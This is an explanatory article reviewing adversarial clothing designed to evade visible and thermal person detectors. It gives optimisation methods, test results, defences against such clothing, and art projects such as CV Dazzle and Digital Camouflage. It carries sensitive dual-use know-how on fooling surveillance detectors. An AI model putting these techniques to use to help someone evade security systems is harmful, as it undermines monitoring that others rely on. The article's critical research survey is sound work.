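Kim and colleagues covered both bands differently, by printing a visible pattern on a suit and sticking transparent window film over parts of it. The film contains very thin layers of metal, which give it a low emissivity. They used one film with an emissivity of 0.06 and another with 0.4, which gave them three levels of thermal brightness, including the bare cloth. In a digital test, using three levels instead of two increased the drop in AP from 59.2 to 82.3 percentage points.

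For the physical test, the researchers recorded 5,400 frames, with the wearer either turning at 6.5 metres from the camera or standing 6 to 12 metres away. They report success rates only as curves. The main drawback is that the film blocks about 30% of the light and adds a metallic tint, which weakens the print underneath.

### Cloth and aluminium that don't overlap

The 2026 outfit avoids this problem by keeping the two materials apart. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues divided a shirt and trousers into squares 25 mm wide, each made of either printed cloth or aluminium film 0.1 mm thick (*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, 2026). Zhu had already used similar film to hide real cars from a thermal detector (*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, 2024).

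The group describes each square $i$ by its red, green, blue and thermal brightness:

$$X_i = p_i\,[r_i, g_i, b_i, t_{body}] + (1 - p_i)\,[r_{film}, g_{film}, b_{film}, t_{film}]$$

If $p_i = 1$, the square is cloth, which can be any colour the printer can produce but shows the wearer's body heat. If $p_i = 0$, the square is film, which looks cold to a thermal camera and has a fixed colour. Each square of film used to improve the thermal pattern leaves one fewer for the printed pattern, so the program has to optimise both together.

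That is difficult because colours can change gradually but a square can't be half cloth and half film. Zhu and colleagues solved this by treating different squares differently at each step:

1. Pick about 70% of the squares at random. Round each one to cloth or film, whichever is closer, and adjust only the printed colours.
2. Treat the remaining squares as mixtures of cloth and film. Keep their colours fixed and adjust only $p_i$.
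3. Make a new random choice for the next step.

Suppose a square has $p_i = 0.55$. If the program rounds it, the square counts as cloth and its colour may change. If the program leaves it as a mixture at the next step and more film would lower the detector's score, $p_i$ may fall to 0.48. The square then becomes film the next time the program rounds it.

The researchers compared this method with three alternatives in digital tests. The straight-through method is related to the one used for AdvTiles. YOLO11 here is two independent detectors, one for each kind of image.

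| Optimisation method | Early fusion | Mid-fusion | Late fusion | YOLO11, visible | YOLO11, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random rounding | 78.6% | 88.4% | 67.2% | 48.2% | 46.4% |
| Gumbel-softmax | 78.6% | 87.8% | 60.0% | 34.0% | 22.6% |
| Straight-through | 95.6% | 96.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Random rounding | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

The Gumbel-softmax method probably did badly because it optimises blends of cloth and film that the finished outfit can't contain. With random rounding, most squares already have their final material at every step.

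### Matching 3D models for both cameras

To cover all viewing angles, the group started from the 3D models of a person and clothes that Hu and colleagues had used for AdvCaT. The models had only visible colours, so the group photographed real clothing with a thermal camera and fitted the photographs to the same UV map. Every point then had both a colour and a thermal brightness.

The program can then render the person in both bands from the same position and paste the two pictures into a matching pair of street images. The researchers tested the patterns every 18 degrees around the body and at 2.5-metre intervals from 2.5 to 20 metres away. A random arrangement of cloth and film had a success rate of at most 15.6%, so the near-perfect results in these tests depend on how the materials are arranged.

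### The filmed test

Five volunteers took part in the physical test, appearing in groups of two, three or four. They wore the adversarial outfit, an outfit with a random pattern of the same kind, or ordinary clothes, or they held a flat patch that another group had designed to work against both visible and thermal cameras. The researchers filmed them with an iPhone 13 Pro and a thermal camera, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. They filmed from all directions, at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The 116 videos provided 5,220 pairs of images.

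An attack succeeded if the detector gave no box with a confidence of at least 0.6 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person:

| Clothing | Early fusion | Mid-fusion | Late fusion | YOLO11, visible | YOLO11, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Random pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Flat patch | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
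| Adversarial outfit | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

The random outfit did no better than ordinary clothes, so wearing metal and coloured squares isn't enough. The computed arrangement added 52 to 64 percentage points. Including the random outfit as a control makes this result much more convincing than most claims about clothing meant to evade two kinds of camera. The comparison with the flat patch is less informative, because a patch held in front of the body can't work when the camera is behind the wearer.

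In the filmed tests, detectors missed people in ordinary clothes far more often than in the digital tests, where the rate was at most 0.4%. People in groups block each other from view, which may explain part of the difference. This blocking may also have led to badly placed boxes, which count as successful attacks at an IoU limit of 0.5. The main text doesn't give results for a lower limit or separate the filmed results by distance, direction or time of day.

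The YOLO11 success rates of 61.2% and 64.4% are for each camera separately. If a security system raises an alarm when either detector finds someone, the outfit has to evade both at the same moment. That could happen in as few as 26% of image pairs or as many as 61%, and it would happen in 39% if the misses were independent.

The outfit worked best against the late-fusion detector, which still found the wearer in about one in five image pairs. The videos averaged 45 pairs each, so at that rate the detector would find a wearer in about nine pairs per video.

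### Transfer between fusion designs

The group also tested the patterns on four detectors that it hadn't used to compute them. The last column is a pair of independent Deformable DETR detectors. All these results are digital:

| Pattern computed on | Unseen early fusion | Unseen mid-fusion | Unseen late fusion | Unseen independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 95.4% | 67.8% | 96.2% | 48.6% |
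| Mid-fusion | 92.4% | 64.4% | 92.1% | 70.6% |
| Late fusion | 91.2% | 71.2% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| YOLO11 pair | 87.0% | 42.0% | 78.6% | 70.4% |
| All four | 94.8% | 76.4% | 97.4% | 99.0% |

The pattern computed on all four designs works best when the system in use is unknown, but the late-fusion pattern is nearly as good. A late-fusion detector can still find the person if the pattern fails in even one band, so the optimisation has to make the pattern strong in every band.

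YOLO11 was an exception. Patterns computed on the three fused detectors succeeded against it at most 1% of the time. The pattern computed on all four detectors reached 96.2%, but that isn't evidence of transfer because YOLO11 was one of the four.

### A T-shirt that reveals its pattern when heated

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a black T-shirt with a pattern that the wearer can switch on, whereas the aluminium outfit's pattern always shows. A layer of heat-sensitive dye covers the print, and battery-powered heating pads lie underneath. The dye turns transparent between 28 and 32 °C, which reveals the print within 50 seconds. The warm pads form a second pattern, visible to thermal cameras. When the shirt cools, it turns black again.

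The researchers first optimised the shape of the pads against a thermal detector, then optimised the colours inside that shape against a visible-light detector. They define the attack success rate as the percentage by which the patch reduces the number of people detected, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. In digital tests, this rate was between 80.2% and 88.6% on one set of thermal images, and between 38.4% and 54.4% on the INRIA photographs.

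The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings. This is surprising because printed patterns usually work less well in front of a camera than in digital tests, and the visible pattern's success rate was well below 80% even digitally. The main text shows example images from the physical tests but doesn't give success rates for each detector or for a control shirt. It reports that the shirt works within 35 degrees and up to 30 metres, with the thermal pattern still working beyond that distance. The aluminium outfit has a lower headline figure but much better evidence, and its test also covered the sides and back.

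### Heat, comfort and other sensors

Hot weather is a problem for all these designs. Above about 30 °C, the aerogel squares in the Tsinghua coat reach nearly the same temperature as the body, and the pattern fades. Aluminium film loses its contrast when the surroundings are as warm as the clothing. On a day above 32 °C, the heat-sensitive T-shirt's print could appear in visible light without the heating pads.

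In less extreme conditions, the coat's success rate was fairly stable, at 78.08% in sunshine, 75.83% under cloud and 74.58% in fog. Over five hours of wear, it fell from 83.17% to 77.83%, perhaps because body heat slowly warmed the insulation. Posture had a larger effect. When volunteers stood with their arms hanging down, the success rate was 81.06%, but it was 60.79% when they crossed their arms, which hid much of the pattern on the front. The success rate dropped quickly at distances beyond 8 metres.

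Aerogel makes clothing bulky, and aluminium film, though thin, blocks air and moisture. The heating pads produce up to 0.4 watts per square centimetre, so a 10 by 10 cm area could draw 40 watts at full power. None of the studies reports how comfortable the clothes were or whether they survived washing.

A pattern that fools thermal cameras is easier to hide from people nearby than one that fools normal cameras. The coat with hidden squares looks ordinary but has no print to fool a normal camera. The aluminium outfit fools both kinds of detector, but anyone nearby can see its coloured squares and metal film.

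Many cars also carry radar, which detects reflected radio waves, or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The designers did not design any of these patterns to fool either sensor, and the clothes do not change the wearer's size or position. Aluminium reflects radio waves well, so the film might even make the wearer easier for radar to detect.

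## One outfit tested against nine defences

Camera operators can respond to adversarial clothing by changing their software. Researchers have proposed many such defences, mostly designed for flat printed patches. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested nine of them against a patterned shirt and trousers. In filmed tests with the Faster R-CNN detector, the outfit hid its wearer in about 96% of frames without a defence and in 65% to 98% with one, depending on which was used.

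### Masking, cleaning and retraining

The most direct defence is to find the patch and cover it before the image reaches the detector. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. The marking often has gaps, so a second step completes it. This step considers squares of a few set sizes at every position and blacks out each one that satisfies

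$$\frac{\text{number of pixels where the marking and the square disagree}}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

where $s$ is the width of the square in pixels and $\gamma$ is a tolerance. Take a patch 100 pixels wide and a tolerance of 0.3. The patch contains 10,000 pixels, so the network can get 3,000 of them wrong and the method will still cover the whole patch. In digital tests with patches of this size, the defence (SAC for short) raised Faster R-CNN's mean average precision over all kinds of object from 14.4% to 45.0%. On clean photographs it stayed at 49.0%.

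Other defences clean the image without looking for a particular shape. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), or LGS, measures how sharply the image changes between neighbouring pixels. Patches tend to have many sharp changes close together, so LGS weakens the image there. Jedi, another of the nine, finds areas where the pixel values are unusually unpredictable and repairs them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that Jedi finds 90% of patches on average and reverses up to 94% of successful attacks.

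Adversarial training changes the detector itself. At each step, the computer calculates the change to a photograph that most increases the detector's error, then adjusts the detector to do better on the changed photograph:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a photograph with correct boxes $y$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, and $\delta$ is the change, limited to $\epsilon$ at every pixel. Zhang and colleagues took their trained detectors from Li, Chen and Hu (2023), *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, who set $\epsilon$ to 4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a change people can hardly see. These detectors had trained on faint noise, never on patches or adversarial clothes.

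The other five defences either vary these ideas or work inside the detector. FNC, for example, caps unusually strong signals in the network, because patches tend to produce them.

### Why clothing is harder to defend against than a patch

Many of these methods assume that the pattern is small and local. SAC's squares are at most 125 pixels wide on COCO photographs. *Local Gradients Smoothing* describes attacks that add noise to one region and leave the main objects untouched. Adversarial training instead assumes that the pattern may cover the whole picture but is faint.

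Zhang and colleagues first tested the effect of patch size, varying the width from 0.2 to 0.3 times the diagonal of the box around the person. In a box of 60 by 180 pixels, the patch grows from 38 to 57 pixels wide, and its share of the area rises from 13% to 30%.

The test used Faster R-CNN with FNC, a defence that doesn't depend on patch size. With the smallest patches, the defended detector's AP was above 53%, compared with 37.30% for the undefended one. Patches computed without knowledge of the defence remained fairly weak as they grew, and AP stayed above 60%. Patches computed against the defended detector became much stronger as they grew, and at the largest size FNC no longer made a significant difference. Every patch had a resolution of 300 by 300 pixels, so larger patches covered more area but had no more detail.

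The paper generalises about defences from a test of one outfit. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide broader support in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. In their digital tests, defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but protected the detector less well against the large ones. Erasing a large patch probably also erases much of the person. A defence that perfectly masks a patterned shirt and trousers leaves little more than a head, hands and feet.

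### How AdvTexture and AdvCaT fared

Older adversarial clothes do badly against some of these defences. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of the nine on the original videos of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The designers had computed both patterns on an undefended Faster R-CNN. The table gives AP for people, where higher means better detection. The first column of results, from clean INRIA photographs, shows how much each defence lowers AP when there is no attack.

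| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21% | 0.23% | 5.94% |
| SAC | 96.21% | 60.80% | 5.94% |
| NAPGuard | 96.10% | 12.96% | 4.62% |
| APE | 96.17% | 0.73% | 9.80% |
| IDBD | 95.09% | 6.97% | 7.92% |
| LGS | 95.93% | 0.44% | 98.83% |
| Jedi | 92.67% | 80.36% | 92.85% |
| Adversarial training | 95.96% | 99.01% | 100.00% |

Adversarial training defeated both garments almost completely, even though the detector had never trained on clothing. LGS did nothing against AdvTexture but worked almost perfectly against AdvCaT, perhaps because LGS weakens hard edges and camouflage has them between its colours. With AdvCaT, SAC gave the same AP as no defence, so it probably found nothing to mask.

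The loss of accuracy looks small on the INRIA photographs, most of which show pedestrians at full length, which makes them easy to detect. On the more varied COCO photographs, Li, Chen and Hu found that adversarial training cut Faster R-CNN's AP over 80 kinds of object from 62.2% to 49.3%. On a stricter measure, AP fell proportionally most for small objects, from 24.3% to 15.0%, compared with a fall from 52.6% to 40.7% for large ones. A shop might accept that loss, but a carmaker that needs to detect distant pedestrians probably wouldn't.

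Zhang, Chang and colleagues didn't test FNC or the ninth defence, UDF. The 2025 study gives a rough idea of how they affect detection, using a 3D model in randomly coloured clothes. The detector's AP was 88.52% with no defence, 89.05% with FNC and 73.25% with UDF. It was only 48.46% with SAC, presumably because SAC misclassified the clothes as a patch and blacked them out.

### Optimising one outfit against several defences

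Zhang and colleagues designed their own clothes on the 3D model used for AdvCaT, but dropped the camouflage so that every pixel of the texture could take any colour. To allow for a print that sits slightly out of place on the body, their program worked on a texture 10% larger than the garment and cut out a piece at a random position at each step. The finished clothes used the central piece.

In digital tests, a texture computed on the undefended detector beat most of the defences, reducing AP to 5.32% or less for seven of them. AP was 7.59% with FNC and 62.65% with adversarial training. The researchers then computed one texture against the adversarially trained detector and another against the detector with FNC. Each texture beat the defence it was computed against, but left at least one other defence with an AP of 24% or more.

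They therefore computed a fourth texture against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: one undefended, one adversarially trained and one with FNC. No defence had an AP above 17.24% against this ensemble texture. The designers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT had suggested using ensembles to fool more detectors, whereas this ensemble covered defences for a single detector.

For the filmed test, a tailor's pattern of shirt and trousers carried each of the four textures. Two actors, 178 and 188 cm tall at the extremes of the reported range, turned around 4 metres from the camera. An attack succeeded if the detector gave no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5. These are the attack success rates, so here a lower number is better for the defence:

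| Defence | Outfit for undefended detector | Outfit for adversarial training | Outfit for FNC | Ensemble outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
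| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |

The paper's abstract gives the undefended result as 96.06%, but its results give 96.09%. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per outfit. If so, the adversarially trained detector found the wearer of the ensemble outfit in 45 frames, and the undefended detector did so in 5.

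SAC and NAPGuard give the same results as the undefended detector for all four outfits, most likely because they found no patch. Seven of the nine defences were not used to compute the ensemble texture. The results against those seven are weaker evidence of transfer than this suggests, because all seven are additions to the same Faster R-CNN, and the ensemble included the undefended version of that detector.

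The detector missed the wearer of two of the outfits more often with Jedi than without it, so Jedi may itself damage the image of the person. A filmed test with ordinary clothes would have settled the question, but the study reports none. Adversarial training is less likely to have caused the misses itself, because the adversarially trained detector missed only 5.47% of frames with a different patterned outfit. The ensemble pattern must therefore account for most of the 64.84% miss rate.

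The ensemble outfit worked best from the front, where its success rate was above 80% against every defence. Like AdvTexture, it was weaker from the side against most of them. It also became less effective as the actors moved further away, except against Jedi and adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the adversarial training result to that defence's weakness with small objects. No defence brought the success rate below 20% at any distance.

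### What the designers knew

The designers had full access to the defended detectors, which greatly increased the success rate. Against adversarial training, the outfit computed without any defence succeeded 5.47% of the time, and the ensemble outfit 64.84%. The rate rose from 28.12% to 82.81% against LGS and from 25.00% to 69.53% against IDBD.

Security researchers test defences this way because easier tests have often made defences look better than they are. The designers of the AARD defence, for example, had reported an AP of 41.5% under attack. When Li, Chen and Hu repeated the attack with smaller steps, AP fell to 0.7%, lower than with no defence. The last column of the table is therefore the most relevant to an operator who wants to know whether a defence can fail.

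The first column is closer to reality for someone choosing a shirt, because a shop doesn't publish which detector or defences it uses. Even Zhang, Chang and colleagues call a test with an uninformed attacker weaker but more realistic.

The filmed results also cover only one detector. In digital tests, Zhang and colleagues defeated the same nine defences on FCOS, where no AP was above 6.74%, but they computed new textures for it. They report no test of the ensemble outfit on FCOS or any other detector. AdvTexture and AdvCaT were already known to transfer poorly between detectors. A wearer facing an unknown camera may have to beat an unfamiliar detector and an unfamiliar defence together.

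### Retraining on known patterns

Once a pattern is public, defenders can train on it. Zheng and colleagues built a collection of 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch and used 60% of it to retrain three defences. They then tested these on two kinds of patch that weren't in the collection, from the Maryland cloak study and the 2019 T-shirt:

| Defence | Maryland patch, before and after | T-shirt patch, before and after |
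|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17% → 71.29% | 34.27% → 64.47% |
| NAPGuard | 52.21% → 73.16% | 50.21% → 70.89% |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.29% → 22.36% | 8.19% → 37.53% |

These are AP figures for people. SAC improved greatly, but Ad-YOLO, which adds "patch" to the classes a detector recognises, still missed most people. The test used flat patches pasted onto photographs, and Zheng and colleagues leave printed clothes to future work. *PBCAT* provides more direct evidence for clothing. Its specially trained detector found people wearing existing adversarial garments in most frames.

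In April 2026, Zhang, Chang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the nine-defence study, proposed a defence meant for clothing as well as patches. It measures contrast in small blocks of the image at several scales. For a block of four pixels with brightness $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below, the contrast between left and right is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b + d - a - c)$$

and similar formulas cover the vertical and diagonal directions. If the left pixels have a brightness of 0.2 and the right ones 0.8, the contrast is 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.17 for the finest scale, so the program blurs the area. With 0.45 and 0.55, the contrast is only 0.1 and the block stays as it is. The image then goes to an adversarially trained detector, which is meant to cope with the faint patterns that remain.

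The combination had an AP of 100% on the AdvTexture and AdvCaT videos. When the researchers computed new digital textures with full knowledge of the defence, AP was 70.08% against AdvTexture and 54.64% against AdvCaT, compared with 29.08% and 39.59% for adversarial training alone. Performance on clean INRIA photographs fell negligibly, but processing took about 2.5 times as long.

The theory behind the defence has a gap. The paper argues that a low-contrast pattern can change the pixels only slightly, which is the case that adversarial training covers. Its proof shows the converse, that slight changes produce low contrast. A large area of one flat colour has no internal contrast but can change every pixel greatly. The tests also leave out the kind of texture that beat the nine defences, in which every pixel can take any colour. That texture had reduced adversarial training to an AP of 5.97%,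 so it would have been the hardest test.

### Combining frames and sensors

An outfit that fails in even a few frames may be useless against a system that combines frames. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues calculated that a detector running at 30 frames per second would still find a vehicle with a 99% effective pattern once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the misses are independent, whereas real ones come in runs. But AdvTexture, at least, is vulnerable to a system that combines frames. In a simulated walk of 327 frames, Zhou and colleagues found that the detector's confidence kept swinging between low and high for AdvTexture but stayed near zero for their own outfit.

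RAND also recommended combining sensors, because a printed patch that fools a camera won't fool radar. The Tsinghua and Berkeley outfit of cloth and aluminium hasn't been tested against radar, but it has since fooled detectors that combine visible and thermal images, so adding a thermal camera is no longer enough.

Extra sensors help only if the software combines them well. RAND's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, but its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds. Each time, it discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement, so it couldn't predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path.

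### RAND's case against hiding attacks

In research sponsored by the US Department of Defense, RAND concluded that attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the military than academic research implied, because they required too much knowledge, were hard to deploy, and often worked less well than cheaper methods. RAND finished the research in August 2021, before any of the all-over garments described here had appeared.

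The best evidence is a field test with a Jeep, a drone and printed patches. The researchers had full access to three detectors, and digital patches cut detection rates to nearly zero. Printed patches disrupted detection only when the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera couldn't resolve the pattern from higher up. RAND estimated that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at military surveillance distances. The test was imperfect, since two of the detectors hadn't trained on desert scenes and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

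The evidence on how much an attacker's knowledge matters is less convincing. RAND attacked a simple image classifier that was normally right 73% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the model and to 18% when the attacker had neither the model nor its training data. Lacking that access made the attack only slightly weaker, but the small, uniform set of images may have made it easy to build a good substitute model.

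The claim about cheaper methods rests mostly on audio tests. A program that identified speakers was right 82% of the time on ordinary recordings. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered this to 70%, but adding static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. For the Jeep, RAND did not compare the adversarial attack with a cheaper method such as a camouflage net.

Later work weakens some of these objections for people near security cameras. A shop camera is metres away, and the patch that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2024 worked well at 15 to 28 metres. All-over prints are also less sensitive to viewing angle than the patch on a Jeep was. But the 2026 tests of AdvTexture and AdvCaT support RAND's view that defenders can adapt quickly. A detector trained only on faint noise found the wearers almost every time, and an operator could install one without knowing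 about either garment.

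## Counter-surveillance fashion, from CV Dazzle to Digital Camouflage

Artists were designing make-up and clothes to confuse surveillance software almost a decade before the KU Leuven patch. The American artist Adam Harvey began in 2010 with CV Dazzle, a series of face-paint and hair designs (CV stands for computer vision). In August 2026, the German artist Simon Weckert presented Digital Camouflage, a shirt whose pattern he computed with the published code for AdvTexture.

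The best-known projects target different kinds of technology:

| Project | Designer | Target | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV Dazzle | Adam Harvey | Face detection | The software misses the wearer's face |
| HyperFace | Adam Harvey | Face detection | The software finds faces that don't exist |
| Stealth Wear | Adam Harvey | Thermal imaging | The camera picks up less body heat |
| Adversarial Fashion | Kate Rose | Number-plate readers | False plates enter the records |
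| Manifesto Collection | Cap_able | Object detection (YOLO) | The software misses the wearer or reports an animal |
| Digital Camouflage | Simon Weckert | Object detection (YOLO) | The software misses the wearer |

Only the last two are meant to defeat a person detector.

### Harvey's designs for faces and body heat

Harvey designed the first CV Dazzle looks to defeat Viola–Jones, a face detector from 2001. It relies on the fact that some parts of a face are usually darker than others. The eyes, for example, are darker than the cheeks below them. The program slides a window across the picture and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. In simplified form, one such comparison is

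$$f = B_{cheeks} - B_{eyes}$$

where $B$ is the average brightness of a rectangle. Take an invented face with a brightness of 130 at the cheeks and 70 at the eyes, and a program that expects a difference of at least 30. The difference is 60, which counts in favour of a face. Dark paint that lowers the cheeks to 85 cuts the difference to 15, which counts against one.

Viola–Jones groups many of these comparisons into stages and discards the window as soon as it fails one stage. The paint and hair therefore only have to disrupt enough comparisons to make the window fail one stage.

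HyperFace, by contrast, makes the program report faces where there are none. Its pattern contains arrangements of light and dark that pass every stage of the Viola–Jones detector. Harvey developed it in 2015 and adapted it for the art group Hyphen-Labs, which showed it at the Sundance Film Festival in 2017. One version was a purple and pink silk scarf with 1,200 pixelated faces, according to LAist. The unusual colours don't prevent detection, because Viola–Jones uses only brightness.

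A member of Hyphen-Labs imagined people wearing the scarf to protests and said that enough of them could "break the surveillance system entirely". That seems too optimistic, because the printed faces would give the software more work without hiding the real ones. A system that compares every face with a police watchlist would probably find no match for the printed faces and could still match the wearer's. Harvey more modestly describes HyperFace as a decoy for one particular algorithm and says it "will not make you invisible".

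Most face detectors are now deep neural networks, which learn their own features from examples. Harvey didn't design either project for them. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reviewed the field in *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design*. In discussing CV Dazzle, the excerpt reproduced by beSpacific reports that face paint is no longer useful for evading any system. Harvey said he tries to point this out, but people paint their faces anyway and assume it works.

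Stealth Wear relies on a physical property of its material instead of a pattern. According to Gizmodo, its light metallic fabrics reflect the wearer's body heat to mask it from drones. Many of the pieces look fairly ordinary, like reflective safety clothing.

In the Tsinghua tests of thermal clothing, insulating the whole garment was much less effective at fooling a detector than using a computed pattern. A metallic hoodie, which also hides body heat, may have the same weakness at short range. It could work better against a drone high overhead, where the wearer is only a few pixels across, but the Tsinghua tests were done at no more than 7 metres.

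### False plates for number-plate readers

Kate Rose introduced clothes patterned with number plates in 2019 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. One design spells out the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects against unreasonable searches. Cameras on police cars, traffic lights and roadside posts find the plates of passing cars, convert them to text and store them with the time and place. The clothes are meant to make these cameras record plates that belong to no car, rather than to hide the wearer.

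According to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*, Rose used trial and error to find patterns that worked, using plate images and open-source plate-reading software. Some fonts failed, and some fabrics and weaves worked better than others. This method is much simpler than computing an adversarial pattern, because the software is supposed to read anything that looks like a plate.

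Rose's shop says the clothes inject "junk data" into the systems that track people's movements, according to Reason's *Privacy-Friendly Fashion for a Surveillance-State Age*. *Tom's Guide* adds that the clothes may also cause a plate reader to miss real plates nearby. That would be much more useful to drivers, but the article gives no measurements of this effect.

The junk data alone would have little effect unless many people wore the clothes. If a camera records 5,000 cars a day and someone walks past it in a shirt with four readable plates, the shirt adds less than 0.1% to the day's records. Every real car is still in the database, and the operator can delete any entry that doesn't match a registered vehicle.

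When Digital Trends asked whether the clothes cause disruption or make a political statement, Rose said that they partly teach people how the technology works, but added, "it does really work." Both answers are reasonable if "work" means getting a license plate reader to record a false plate, which doesn't make anyone harder to track.

### Cap_able's knitwear and NtechLab's reply

Rachele Didero, the founder of the Italian fashion company Cap_able, began working on anti-surveillance clothing in 2019 while studying in New York. The Mozilla Foundation reports that she had become increasingly aware of biometric cameras around the city and asked a friend in computer science for help. She founded the company in 2022, according to Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*.

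Most adversarial clothes are printed, but Cap_able knits its patterns into the fabric. Domus' *Designing privacy* (2023) describes its first line, the Manifesto Collection, as cotton knitwear made with a patented technique.

Knitting limits a pattern's resolution and colours more than printing does. Each stitch acts roughly like a pixel, so a panel 40 cm across with 2 mm stitches is only 200 pixels wide, and the machine can use only a few colours of yarn. The coarse resolution may not matter much, since cameras blur fine detail. The colours probably matter more. As with Voronoi camouflage, changing them after the pattern is computed could ruin the effect, so a knitwear designer should choose the yarns first. Knitted cotton also stretches easily, which distorts the pattern as the wearer moves.

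Cap_able's clothes are widely presented as protection against facial recognition. Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) says they are designed to confuse such systems and keep them from collecting biometric data. The 2023 article says the patterns can block recognition or make software classify the wearer as an animal.

Cap_able's own tests used YOLO, which detects objects but doesn't identify faces. In 2023, the facial recognition developer NtechLab ran its software on Cap_able's demonstration video. NtechLab's communications director, Alexander Tomas, told the trade publication Biometric Update that the software had detected every face. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab also supplied two videos of its software detecting and recognising people in the clothes.

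Both companies' results can be true because the two programs detect different things. If a woman wears one of the sweaters with her face uncovered, YOLO may classify her patterned body as a giraffe or detect nothing, while NtechLab's software still recognises her face.

NtechLab's result is therefore evidence against the claim that the sweaters protect people from facial recognition, but it doesn't show that they fail against YOLO. Tests on YOLO could never have established the facial recognition claim. NtechLab has a commercial interest in the result, and footage made to show off clothes is probably easier for face software than street camera footage. But the result isn't surprising, because finding a bare face in a clear video is an ordinary task for such software.

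Tomas argued that designing clothes to evade several facial recognition algorithms at once would be difficult because the algorithms all work differently. Cap_able has a more basic problem, because even a pattern that defeated every person detector would leave the wearer's face exposed.

Didero told the Mozilla Foundation that Cap_able's priority is to confuse technology that collects biometric data in real time, which she considers the most harmful to human rights. Live facial recognition is the best-known example, but a sweater tested only on YOLO isn't designed to stop it.

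### Digital Camouflage and the cameras at Kottbusser Tor

Weckert was already known for slowly pulling a handcart with 99 phones along a street in 2020, which made Google Maps show a traffic jam that didn't exist. Digital Camouflage is a response to a police project at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station in Berlin. The cameras there are the first in the city that police operate with object recognition, according to *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026).

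In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) describes the Berlin system as a "behaviour scanner" that sorts what passers-by do into normal and suspicious. He argues that to recognise a punch, such software also has to classify dancing, hugging and other harmless movements, so it analyses everyone all the time. He says that three more locations will follow and that the manufacturer's name is secret. He also told Koebler that the software could detect homeless people lying on the ground and alert the police.

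The shirt has a bright, blurred pattern, which Weckert computed with the open-source code from Hu and colleagues' AdvTexture study. He also cites Zhou and colleagues' walking outfit and the outfit that Zhang and colleagues tested against nine defences. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, he describes the same kind of optimisation loop that the KU Leuven group used.

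Weckert says the pattern works because strong colour transitions activate the detector's early layers, while overlapping shapes break up the body's outline so that the network can't combine the parts into a figure. That is plausible, but the loop only rewards a lower score and doesn't show how the pattern achieves it. The Maryland study gives a reason to doubt his explanation, because its square pattern left most of the body's outline intact and also stopped detectors from finding television sets.

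Koebler watched a demonstration while reporting for 404 Media. A camera was connected to a large screen, where the software drew a green box labeled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared each time he held the shirt up in front of him and came back when he lowered it.

The repetition makes it clear that holding up the shirt caused the misses, but Koebler describes no comparison with a plain shirt, so we can't tell how much the pattern contributed. A shirt held in front of someone covers much of the torso, which can cause some misses by itself. It also hangs fairly flat and faces the camera, much like the KU Leuven cardboard, so wearing it while walking and turning would be a harder test.

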